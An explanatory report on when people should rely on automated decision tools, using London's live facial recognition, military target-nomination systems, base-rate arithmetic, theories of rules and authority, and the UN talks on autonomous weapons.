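# Human judgement and rules in deciding when to trust automated decision tools in military and legal settings

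## Automated tools and what it means to rely on them

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation to use in a decision. Armed forces use them to sort intelligence and propose targets. Police forces use them to look for wanted people in crowds, and some courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence. In each case someone has to decide whether to act on the output. An organisation can set a rule for this in advance or leave the decision to a person who knows the case, and most do some of both.

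On 23 February 2024 a police camera near London Bridge scanned the face of Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker. The camera fed a live facial recognition system, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software found a close resemblance to Thompson's brother, who was wanted for breach of bail, and officers received an alert. The officers doubted that they had the right person, but they questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. They let him go after checking police records on the brother and seeing a copy of Thompson's passport photograph on his phone. This account comes from Holgate and Farbey (2026), the judges who heard Thompson's later challenge to the police policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*.

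Relying on a tool means acting wholly or partly on its output without independently establishing the same point. The officers relied on the alert when they approached Thompson, but they did not treat it as enough to arrest him. Independent evidence that supports a tool's conclusion is corroboration. The passport photograph was independent of the software, but it was evidence against the tool's conclusion.

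### Types of tool

Calling all of this software "AI" does little to help people decide which of it to trust, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue from military examples in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Primer sells software that, according to its marketing, picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and gives an analyst a short summary. Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, matches faces against what it says are 10 billion images. Israel's Lavender system proposes people as targets, and its Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, who said it calculates a risk score from phone records, social media connections and changes of address, then flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack.

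These tools go wrong in different ways. A face matcher may misidentify people from some ethnic groups more often than others, a problem that hardly applies to the audio software. That software may instead treat a harmless local expression as suspicious because its makers trained it on too little local speech.

Risk scores pose a different problem because the user can't check them by direct comparison. An officer with a face alert can compare two pictures, but nobody can see an 80% likelihood of belonging to an armed group by looking at a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly analysed Pakistani mobile phone data and scored each person on how strongly their travel and contacts suggested that they were a courier for a terrorist organisation. An analyst who received a high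 score could check it only by gathering other evidence about that person.

Nadibaidze and her co-authors also group systems by whether they describe what is in the data, predict, or recommend a course of action. A recommendation leaves less for the user to work out, which is one reason to treat target nomination as a more serious use than intelligence sorting. But Wood and colleagues note that both kinds of system can make exactly the same mistakes, and that the difference lies in what their outputs lead to. Sorted intelligence can still lead to an attack. By one estimate that Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting.

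How a system was built also matters. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, contrasts fixed formulas with machine learning. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same figures, and a user can follow the calculation. A machine-learning system develops its own model from examples, so it may identify a missile by its likeness to objects labelled "missile" in its training data. Such a system is often opaque, meaning that its users, and sometimes its makers, cannot trace how an input led to an output. If it labels a lorry as a missile launcher, the operator may be unable to find out which features of the lorry were responsible. An opaque model can still be accurate, and on complicated tasks it may well do better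 than a fixed formula.

### Three decisions to rely on a tool

By the time an officer sees an alert, other people have already decided to rely on the software. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) set out these decisions for British immigration officers looking for people who return in breach of a deportation order, or whom the courts or prosecutors want for immigration offences. The department has authorised the technology in general, for now only at ports, under a written policy and a senior responsible officer. An authorising officer must then approve each deployment, including its place, time and watchlist, for no more than three days at a time. When an alert comes, the software's operator may favour approaching the person, but an engagement officer has to be satisfied that the images match and makes the final decision.

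The same layers exist in the military, where a defence ministry fields a target-nomination system, a commander decides to use it in a particular operation, and an officer accepts or rejects one building it nominates.

The ministry can ask how often the system errs over thousands of trials. The commander has to judge whether the coming operation resembles those trials, given the terrain, the enemy's efforts to deceive and the age of the data. The officer has a single output and whatever else is known about that building. Later decisions cannot fully correct earlier ones. An engagement officer at a port can reject a bad alert but cannot change the setting that produced it, and will never hear about a wanted person the software missed. The commander of a deployment has more power, since both the Home Office procedures and the London police policy let the commander suspend all of it at any time.

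Holland Michel warns in the ICRC study that when one system merges several steps of analysis that people used to carry out separately, the user's only remaining judgement may be whether to rely on the system. That judgement then has to cover every step the system performs.

### Rules, standards and practical judgement

A rule is an instruction that settles in advance what to do when certain facts are present. Under the Home Office procedures, for example, staff must not load a watchlist more than 24 hours before a deployment starts, and the authorising officer must confirm that the software's matching threshold, the similarity score at which two images trigger an alert, is above 0.64. A standard is an instruction that people must work out how to apply in each case, such as the requirement in the same procedures that a deployment be necessary and proportionate.

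Practical judgement is the ability to see what matters in a particular case and decide what to do when the rules don't fully determine it. An officer uses it when she notices that glare has spoiled the camera image, or that the man in front of her is 20 years too young, and lets him pass. Aristotle called the settled, experienced form of this ability *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom.

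Real policies combine these. The London police adopted their current policy in September 2024, some months after the Thompson stop. The force generally expects officers to approach and question a person after an alert, but the approach must not be automatic, so an officer with doubts has discretion. An alert by itself should not be sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. Holgate and Farbey upheld the policy. Under the legal test in the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), a policy may leave discretion to officers if it constrains them enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

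### Relying too much and too little

Calibrated reliance means following a tool when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. For example, an analyst might accept a machine translation of routine radio traffic but send a message full of slang to a native speaker. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats calibrated reliance as an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

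Researchers often measure reliance by having people answer a question, see the tool's advice and answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) sets out the possible results. A person who starts with the right answer should keep it when the advice is wrong, and changing it counts as over-reliance. A person who starts with the wrong answer should change it when the advice is right. If the person and the tool agree from the start, the method cannot show whether the person relied on the tool.

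The method fits police work badly. The officers at London Bridge had no first answer about Thompson, because the alert drew their attention to him. Experimenters also score people against a known correct answer, which an officer does not have. An officer who follows a well-supported alert that turns out to be false is unlucky, but may not have judged badly.

Automation bias means giving a tool's output, or a lack of output, more weight than the tool's reliability warrants. A guard who ignores a visibly armed man because the sensor raised no alarm shows this bias. In 2019, University of Essex researchers reviewing the London police trials of live facial recognition observed a "presumption to intervene" among officers, Computer Weekly reported. Whether such a presumption is a bias depends on how often the alerts are right.

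The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a tool's output when there was better reason to follow it. For example, a commander might switch off a reliable warning system after one false alarm. Under-use can be the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to follow correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their initial answer was right. Those teams were not deciding whether to detain anyone, so the balance could easily differ in policing or military command.

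### Error rates and base rates

In a hypothetical case, an army screens 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are combatants. Its tool flags 90% of the combatants and 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people flagged, 90 (about 15%) are combatants. The proportion is low because the base rate, the share of cases in a population that have the property the tool looks for, is only 1%. The tool flags 5% of non-combatants and 90% of combatants, but there are so many more non-combatants that they make up most of the people flagged.

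A salesman could call this tool "90% accurate" because it finds 90% of combatants. He could also call it 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, though a tool that never flagged anybody would reach 99% on that measure. The officer needs a different number, the probability that a person with a flag is a combatant. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of combatants flagged and *f* the share of other people flagged, that probability is

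*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the figures above, the proportion of flags that are correct is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. If half of the people screened were combatants, as might happen at a captured barracks, a tool with the same error rates would be right in about 95% of its flags.

A flag in the town still raises the probability that someone is a combatant from 1% to 15%. That may be a good reason to look for more intelligence about the person, but it is a very poor reason to attack. If a second source had the same error rates and erred independently of the tool, it would flag 81 of the 90 flagged combatants and about 25 of the 495 others, so roughly 77% of the people flagged by both would be combatants. All of that gain depends on the errors being independent. Another program reading the same phone records will tend to repeat the first program's mistakes, so its agreement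 may hardly raise the probability above 15%.

Even people whose work requires this reasoning find it hard. von Felten and colleagues give the standard medical example, a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. With a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but physicians often give a far higher figure. Some researchers recommend working with counts of people instead of percentages.

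Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) measures accuracy with two rates. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system gives a correct alert for nine of them, its true recognition rate is 90%. If it gives one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass, its false alert rate is 0.1%. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more wanted people. An officer can't judge how far to trust an alert from these two rates alone, because neither includes the base rate, which is the share of people passing who are on the watchlist.

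Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, according to Holgate and Farbey, the London police system gave one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false, or about one for every 47 true alerts. Wanted people were rare in those crowds, but false alerts were much rarer, so an alert was usually right. The Home Office procedures refer to a limit of one false alert per 1,000 people. A system running at that limit, in a crowd with the same share of wanted people, would give about 33 false alerts for every 47 true ones, so about two in five of its alerts would be wrong. Actual performance may be far better than the limit, but a limit that sounds strict still permits a system whose alerts deserve much less trust than London's.

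Error rates also depend on how a force uses the system. When the National Physical Laboratory tested it at the 0.6 threshold that London used at the time, false matches rose from 1 in 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000 people to 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. An officer who approves a longer watchlist therefore makes each passer-by more likely to set off a false alert.

The 2.1% figure was also an average across all of London's alerts, and it was a poor guide to the alert about Thompson. A wanted man's brother is much more likely than a stranger to resemble the picture on the watchlist, so anyone who knew of the family connection had good reason to discount the figure.

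## Choosing between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgement

A police force could let officers judge each facial recognition alert individually, considering the camera, the crowd and anything else they know about the person. Or it could set a rule in advance, such as "stop nobody on a match that scores below 0.64". Either way, some decisions will be wrong. Legal philosophers and economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly without software in mind, and much of their work applies to decision-support systems.

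### How a rule works

Once the few facts that a rule names are present, the person applying it may not reconsider whether its result is good. Under the instruction above, an officer who sees a score of 0.63 must let the man walk on, regardless of the man's manner, the quality of the light, or any strong feeling the officer has about him.

Rules are also general. "Stop that van" applies to one event, while "stop every white van" applies to a class of events, and that class rarely fits the rule's purpose exactly. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. The score rule has the same faults. It rejects a correct match that scored 0.60 because the picture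 was blurred, and it does not stop an officer from acting on a 0.90 match with the wanted man's twin.

Cases also arise that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may be unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy. Hart argued that better drafting can't solve this, because lawmakers do not know every combination of facts that will arise and so have not settled what they would want in each. For example, a requirement that an officer compare the two faces herself seems clear, but it does not settle whether she may use a camera image that the software has sharpened by adding details the camera did not record. Aristotle used the term equity for the correction of a general law in such a case.

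When following a rule would not serve its purpose, people can treat it as a rule of thumb and set it aside, or they can follow it anyway. Schauer (1993) reserves the word "rule" for instructions that people follow anyway, and calls these entrenched. His chapter *The Entrenchment of Generalizations*, in *Playing by the Rules*, contrasts entrenchment with conversation, where a speaker can qualify a generalisation as soon as someone mentions an exception. The US Supreme Court treated a filing deadline as entrenched in 1985, when it held claimants to the words "before December 31" although they had filed on December 31 and the drafters had obviously made a mistake.

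A decision-maker can also take a middle position, judging each case on its merits but counting the value of having a rule as one of those merits. Schauer regards fixed rules, case-by-case judgement and this middle position as points on a scale, so an agency is choosing how strong the reason for an exception must be.

### Why follow a rule that gives the wrong answer

Schauer does not consider over- and under-inclusive rules defective, as the reviewer DeCew points out. His main argument is that allowing exceptions can lead to more mistakes than following the rule. Suppose the law forbids police to bug a suspect without a court order except in listed emergencies, and an officer has a case outside the list in which bugging really would be best. If she may make an exception, other officers may do the same whenever they believe they have such a case, and some of them will be mistaken. A procedure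 that leads to six mistakes in a thousand cases is better than one that leads to ten, even if everyone can see that some of the six are mistakes.

The argument depends on the numbers, and Schauer does not claim that rules are always better. Opponents such as the philosopher Michael Moore hold that a judge should not help bring about an unjust result. Schauer replies that a judge who tries to get each decision right may not get the most decisions right overall.

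People may judge single cases less well than they think. The legal scholar Sherwin describes research suggesting that a judge settling a concrete dispute gives too much weight to facts that come readily to mind and too little to background probabilities, which is the base-rate mistake again. The same mistake can affect rules, since officials often write them in response to one notorious incident.

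Rules also allocate power, so an officer who is right about the bugging may still lack the authority to decide on it, just as the US Congress may not rewrite the Constitution merely because it could make improvements. Similarly, an analyst who privately lowers a matching threshold has made a decision that belongs to the authorising officer.

None of this shows that the officer should obey a rule she is sure is wrong. Schauer allows that she may have good reason to break it, and that the system's designer may have equally good reason to stop her. He calls this the asymmetry of authority. The designer cannot tell in advance which confident officers will be right, so the rule has to cover all of them.

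### When deferring to an authority is rational

The officer still needs a way to tell when she should defer to someone else's decision. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, has three parts. An authority's directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The authority is normally legitimate if those people would act better on these reasons by following the directives than by deciding for themselves. When both conditions hold, the directive replaces their own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh.

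For example, a bomb-disposal officer may order residents out of a street. The residents already have reason to avoid an explosion, and they will do so better by obeying than by judging the device themselves. A resident who treats the order as one opinion among several misunderstands why the expert is there.

Raz's critics dispute different parts of his account of authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the fact that we would do better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for saying that they have authority. An investor may give excellent instructions, but that doesn't oblige anyone to obey her. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that reasons which exclude other reasons are never needed in deliberation. *Against Deference to Authority* accepts that following the state's law is useful, but concludes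 that a habit of obeying automatically, which people can break in unusual cases, would probably lead to better results than excluding other reasons altogether.

### Whether a tool can pass Raz's test

Taken literally, the test does not apply to software. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains that authority in Raz's sense involves a subject who issues directives and claims the right to do so. A face-matching program does neither, so if an officer must act on its alerts, the directive comes from the police force.

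A narrower version of the test makes more sense. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A tool could have theoretical authority. The officer would then ask whether she would identify people correctly more often by accepting the tool's answer than by relying on her own eyes. Even if she would, she would still have to decide whether to stop the man, which also depends on how serious the offence is and how much the stop would frighten or humiliate him, and the matching score reflects neither.

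*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the case for complete deference on questions of fact. Suppose a tool is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and an officer in 80%, and that their errors are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases, and the tool is right in about five out of six of those. The officer is right 95% of the time if she always accepts the tool's answer, but 87.5% of the time if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree.

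But she may know something about when the tool fails. Suppose glare spoils 5% of the images, and on those the tool is right only half the time while the officer is still right 80% of the time. If she overrides the tool when there is glare and follows it otherwise, she is right 96.5% of the time, which is better than either alone. The gain is small, and it disappears if she too often sees glare where there is none.

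Lange rejects complete deference, partly because opaque systems show no hesitation and give users few signs that something has gone wrong. In his account a user should by default defer to a tool that has proved its superiority, but should withhold or revisit deference on any of four grounds:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the tool;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring error;
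- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the tool plausibly did not consider.

The family connection in the Thompson case is a good example of the last of these grounds. This ground is also the easiest to abuse, because a user can nearly always find something the tool did not consider. Unless the new reason has to be strong, users will be able to make an exception in nearly every case. Lange describes the user as adding the tool's output to other evidence, but these steps work more like a presumption that the user needs a particular kind of reason to set aside. He expects few current systems to qualify easily even for this presumption.

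Any version of Raz's test needs a record of how often the tool and the human were right. In medicine, researchers can measure the accuracy of machine advice with statistical studies and randomised trials, as *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) observes. When a judge detains a defendant because a tool predicted rearrest, there may be nothing to measure the prediction against, because nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. The court then cannot establish either that the tool passes the test or that the judge would do better without it.

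### What rules and judgement cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this once, in advance, when they write a rule. If they set a standard instead, each person who wants to comply must pay for advice or guess, and a court must later decide what the standard meant in that case. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, while standards suit rare and varied ones. Kaplow adds that people can usually find out what a rule requires more easily than what a standard requires, so they are more likely to follow it.

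He also separates this question from how detailed the law is, since a rule can list thirty conditions and a court can apply a standard crudely. Critics who call rules over-inclusive often compare careful judgement with a simple rule, when the fair comparison is with a rule that takes as much into account.

A simple model based on this comparison shows when a rule about relying on a tool is worth writing. Let *F* be the cost of researching and writing the rule, *n* the number of cases, *c* the cost of having a person judge one case, and *L* the loss from one mistake. The rule gives the wrong answer in a share *r* of cases and judgement in a share *j*. Applying the rule costs nothing extra. The total costs are then

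rule: *F* + *nrL*

judgement: *nc* + *njL*

and the rule is cheaper when

*n*[*c* + (*j* − *r*)*L*] > *F*.

The expression in square brackets is what the rule saves on each case. It is the staff time plus the difference in the cost of errors, which is negative if people make fewer mistakes than the rule.

Suppose a rule costs 200,000 to write, judging a case costs 30, a mistake costs 5,000, and the rule is wrong in 4% of cases.

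| Error rate of judgement | Saving per case from the rule | Cases needed before the rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | more than 2,500 |
| 4% | 30 | more than 6,666 |
| 3.5% | 5 | more than 40,000 |
| 3.4% | 0 | never pays |
| 3% | −20 | never pays |

If people make mistakes in 3.5% of cases, they make fewer than the rule does, but the rule still costs less overall if there are enough cases. Its errors cost 200 per case, while judgement costs 205, with 175 for errors and 30 for staff time. If people make mistakes in only 3% of cases, their errors cost 150 and judgement costs 180 in total, so the rule is more expensive however many cases there are.

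A change of half a percentage point in *j* moves the answer from "above 40,000 cases" to "never", and few agencies know their own staff's error rate that precisely. To estimate a rate of about 3.5% to within half a point, an agency would need a random sample of more than 5,000 decisions for which it later learned the right answer, which may never happen in bail cases.

In the model, high stakes favour whichever method makes fewer mistakes, although people often say they call for human judgement. If judgement errs in 3.5% of cases and the rule in 4%, raising the loss from a mistake from 5,000 to 6,000 removes the rule's advantage. If judgement instead errs in 5% of cases, the same increase makes the rule worthwhile sooner. When a mistake may kill someone, the cost of staff time hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether the rule's error rate, *r*, is lower than judgement's, *j*.

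### Where the model fails

Anyone using the model must put a price on every harm. If judgement has an error rate of 3.5%, the rule saves 300,000 over 100,000 cases but makes 500 more mistakes. If each of those mistakes is a wrongful detention, the agency locks up 500 more people and saves 600 for each of them, after counting each detention as a cost of 5,000. Some people would reject any price for a wrongful detention. The law often rejects pricing harms too. For example, a commander may not attack someone he knows to be a civilian, however much it would save.

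A single figure for *L* also does not distinguish between stopping an innocent person and missing a wanted one. An agency can give each kind of mistake its own rate and weight, but it will then have to say openly how many missed suspects are as bad as one wrongful stop.

Errors may also fall mainly on one group. If the rule makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and 300 of them are among the 1,000 cases that concern members of a minority, the average error rate is 4%, but it is 30% for the minority and about 1% for everyone else. The total cost is the same as if the mistakes were evenly spread, so the model does not reveal the problem. Judgement can be just as unequal, and the inequality may be harder to find because there is no written criterion to examine. An agency could set a maximum error rate for every group before it compares costs.

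Opponents learn fixed rules and adapt to them. If wanted people discover that police never act on a match below a certain score, they have a reason to wear whatever lowers the score, and *r* rises. An officer using judgement may notice that a man is wearing a ski mask in July and act despite the low score. Keeping the rule secret helps for a while, but it also prevents innocent people from challenging it. Kaplow argues that people adapt their conduct to rules more readily than to standards, which is useful for regulating drivers but becomes a drawback when an enemy army is adapting.

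The tool may also change. A threshold of 0.64 applies to scores from a particular program, and after an update the same score may mean a different chance of error. The *n* in the model is therefore the number of cases the agency handles before it has to rewrite the rule, which may be far fewer than its total. In the example with judgement at 3.5%, a rule that lasts for 10,000 cases saves 50,000 and costs 200,000. Updates can also affect judgement, because officers who learned when to trust the old version may keep trusting the new one in the same situations.

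### Four ways to constrain reliance

The police and immigration policies on facial recognition combine four kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Example | What the officer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No arrest on an alert alone | Whether there is enough other evidence |
| Threshold | No alert at or below a score of 0.64 | What to do about alerts above it |
| Required procedure | A named officer approves each deployment | Whether to approve it |
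| Rebuttable presumption | Approach the person after an alert unless there is good reason not to | Whether the reason is good enough |

A ban makes most sense when a mistake would be irreparable or when nobody can say how often the tool is wrong. However, it also prevents the agency from using the tool's correct outputs. Bans also have open texture, meaning that it can be unclear how their wording applies to a particular case, and in this example the unclear word is "alone". An officer who receives an alert and then decides that the man looks nervous could say that she has two pieces of evidence, though she might never have thought him nervous without the alert. The ban needs to define corroboration to be of much use.

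Thresholds are easy to apply and audit, but they can treat nearly identical cases differently and very different cases the same. With a threshold of 0.64, scores of 0.639 and 0.641 lead to opposite results, while 0.65 and 0.95 lead to the same one. A worse problem is that staff may assume anything within the limit is permitted. Armed forces run this risk when they set a maximum number of expected civilian deaths for a strike, because a strike below that number may still be unlawful.

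Procedures leave the outcome open. Schauer distinguishes rules that set who decides, and how, from rules that determine the decision. A police officer who must ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour only has to find out each driver's speed, whereas one told to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what safe driving is. A required second opinion assigns someone to judge the case but leaves the conclusion to them. It suits varied cases in which the relevant facts are hard to list. It also adds work to every case, and it lowers the error rate only if the second person has the time and information to disagree.

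A presumption comes closest to what Lange recommends for tools. In Schauer's version, the decision-maker follows the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to, and a slightly better result is not enough. One objection is that she cannot know whether such a reason exists without examining the whole case, which would make the presumption pointless. Schauer tentatively suggests that she need only look at the case quickly and stay alert to anything obvious. A quick look takes little time, but it will miss problems that only show up on investigation, such as an out-of-date watchlist.

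The agency must also decide whether the presumption should be for or against trusting the tool. It seems reasonable to presume in favour of the tool when the next step is to look at a picture again, and against it when the next step is an arrest or an attack. A mistaken second look does very little harm, so there is little need to make officers justify it.

How hard a presumption is to rebut depends partly on what happens to people who rebut it. Schauer considers punishing everyone who breaks a rule, including those who turn out to have been right, but doubts that most societies would be willing to do this. The alternative is to punish only those who turn out to have been wrong, but severely. If a mistaken override harms an officer's career nine times as much as a mistaken decision to follow the tool, and she is thinking only of her career, she should override only when she is more than 90%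 sure that the tool is wrong. A force that investigates every mistaken override but never investigates a mistaken decision to follow the tool raises that threshold to nearly 100%, however much discretion its written policy gives her.

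## Authorising a tool: bans, conditions and required human review

Whoever authorises a tool can forbid some uses and allow others only if a person reviews the output. Armed forces have written such terms mainly for weapons, and the European Union has written them for police forces, courts and businesses.

### Military policies

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Designers must build both so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

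The word "appropriate" makes this a standard. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called it a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every situation. A ship's crew under missile attack may have time only to switch the guns to automatic, while a drone pilot watching a house for six hours can consider that one target at length.

In addition to this standard, the directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. Some human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The review rules do not specify how much human judgement is enough, so the officials must decide.

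Britain and Australia have made a similar choice. The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion website, compares the wording Australia and its allies use. The table also includes the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed.

| Policy | Standard for human involvement | More definite requirements |
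|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Senior review before development and before fielding |
| UK policy (2022 and 2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" and "context-appropriate human involvement" | Legal review of new weapons |
| Australian Defence AI policy (2026) | Values-based principles and "proportionate controls" | Legal review of new weapons |
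| Political Declaration (2023) | "Appropriate care" by the people who use the tool | Legal reviews, testing and training, none of them legally binding |

The Cove's article illustrates this gap with a fictional Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a coalition partner's software. The commander has to ask the legal officer whether Australian or partner standards apply, because no published Australian doctrine explains how to handle a recommendation from a partner's software. The article also proposes requiring a new legal review whenever a supplier updates or retrains a model. Otherwise, a force might keep relying on a review of software it no longer uses.

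The Political Declaration is weaker than the US directive because nobody can enforce it, but it applies more broadly, to military AI in general, including software that only gives advice. The directive's senior review is for autonomous weapons, so it would not cover a program like Lavender, which only proposes targets. A February 2023 draft of the declaration contained its clearest rule, a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version that November omitted it.

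The US directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gave the department 90 days to issue an update and required it to review the directive every year. The government had still not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report relaying a Washington Post investigation.

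### "Human judgement and control" in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it repeatedly.

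Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a version from November 2024 already described human control and judgement as essential. The usual phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combined "judgment", the term the United States preferred, with the "meaningful human control" that many other states and campaigners demanded. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records that delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025.

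The phrase's position in the draft also mattered. It was first in a section on existing law, where a state could treat it as a summary of duties it already had. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the chair told observers in January 2026 that he had moved it to a section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. There it looked more like a new duty. Some observers wanted the draft to go further and say that people must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets.

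The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. According to in den Bosch's presentation in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the text by then required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

Tan reports that US and Russian diplomats made heavy cuts near the end of the talks, removing several of the more definite requirements. One required humans to review AI-identified military targets before a strike, and another required users to take ethics into account. The diplomats also deleted wording that weapons should operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), which reports from the same investigation.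 The clause on reviewing targets came closest to a rule about acting on a tool's output. Without it, each state has to decide whether "human judgement" means that somebody checks each target.

States expressed quite different views of what they had accepted. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia told the later preparatory meeting that human control was important, but that each state should choose its form. Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text good enough to start negotiations on a treaty.

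The report is more precise about which weapons it covers. In den Bosch put on record that the report's description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular group of targets that the attackers have picked out and a class of targets within which the system chooses. A commander who sends a weapon against a tank column that her staff have identified has made the choice herself, but if she sends it to find and attack any tanks in a valley, the system chooses and the weapon falls within the description.

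### What the Review Conference decided

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 but did not agree to negotiate a new treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide after the draft is finished whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

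A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on AI weapons by 2028, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference text changed overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was still to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed, and the experts' mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

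Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a negotiating conference, which requires the agreement of a majority of the parties rather than consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 states. According to JURIST, the campaign counted 98 states at the November conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A treaty made this way might not include the states with the most advanced weapons. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which other states negotiated outside the convention.

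### Binding rules or general standards

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* proposes that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. States would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on the kind of target and the area, duration and scale of use. For example, a commander might be allowed to send a weapon against radar stations in an uninhabited area for one hour.

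The ICRC's main reason is that users will often not know who or what these weapons will strike, or where and when. It adds that common rules would give developers clarity and save them from expensive redesigns. It also argues that states should act early, as they did when they banned blinding lasers before armies had deployed them widely. Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that target people, and worries that negotiators have focused so much on compliance with existing law that they are neglecting human control for its own sake.

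Russia holds that international humanitarian law already applies in full and that nobody has made a convincing case for preventive restrictions. Its delegate also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that attacks cause. JURIST reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Turkey wants any document to remain a description of what states agree on and to allow for functions that a weapon performs within limits a person has already authorised.

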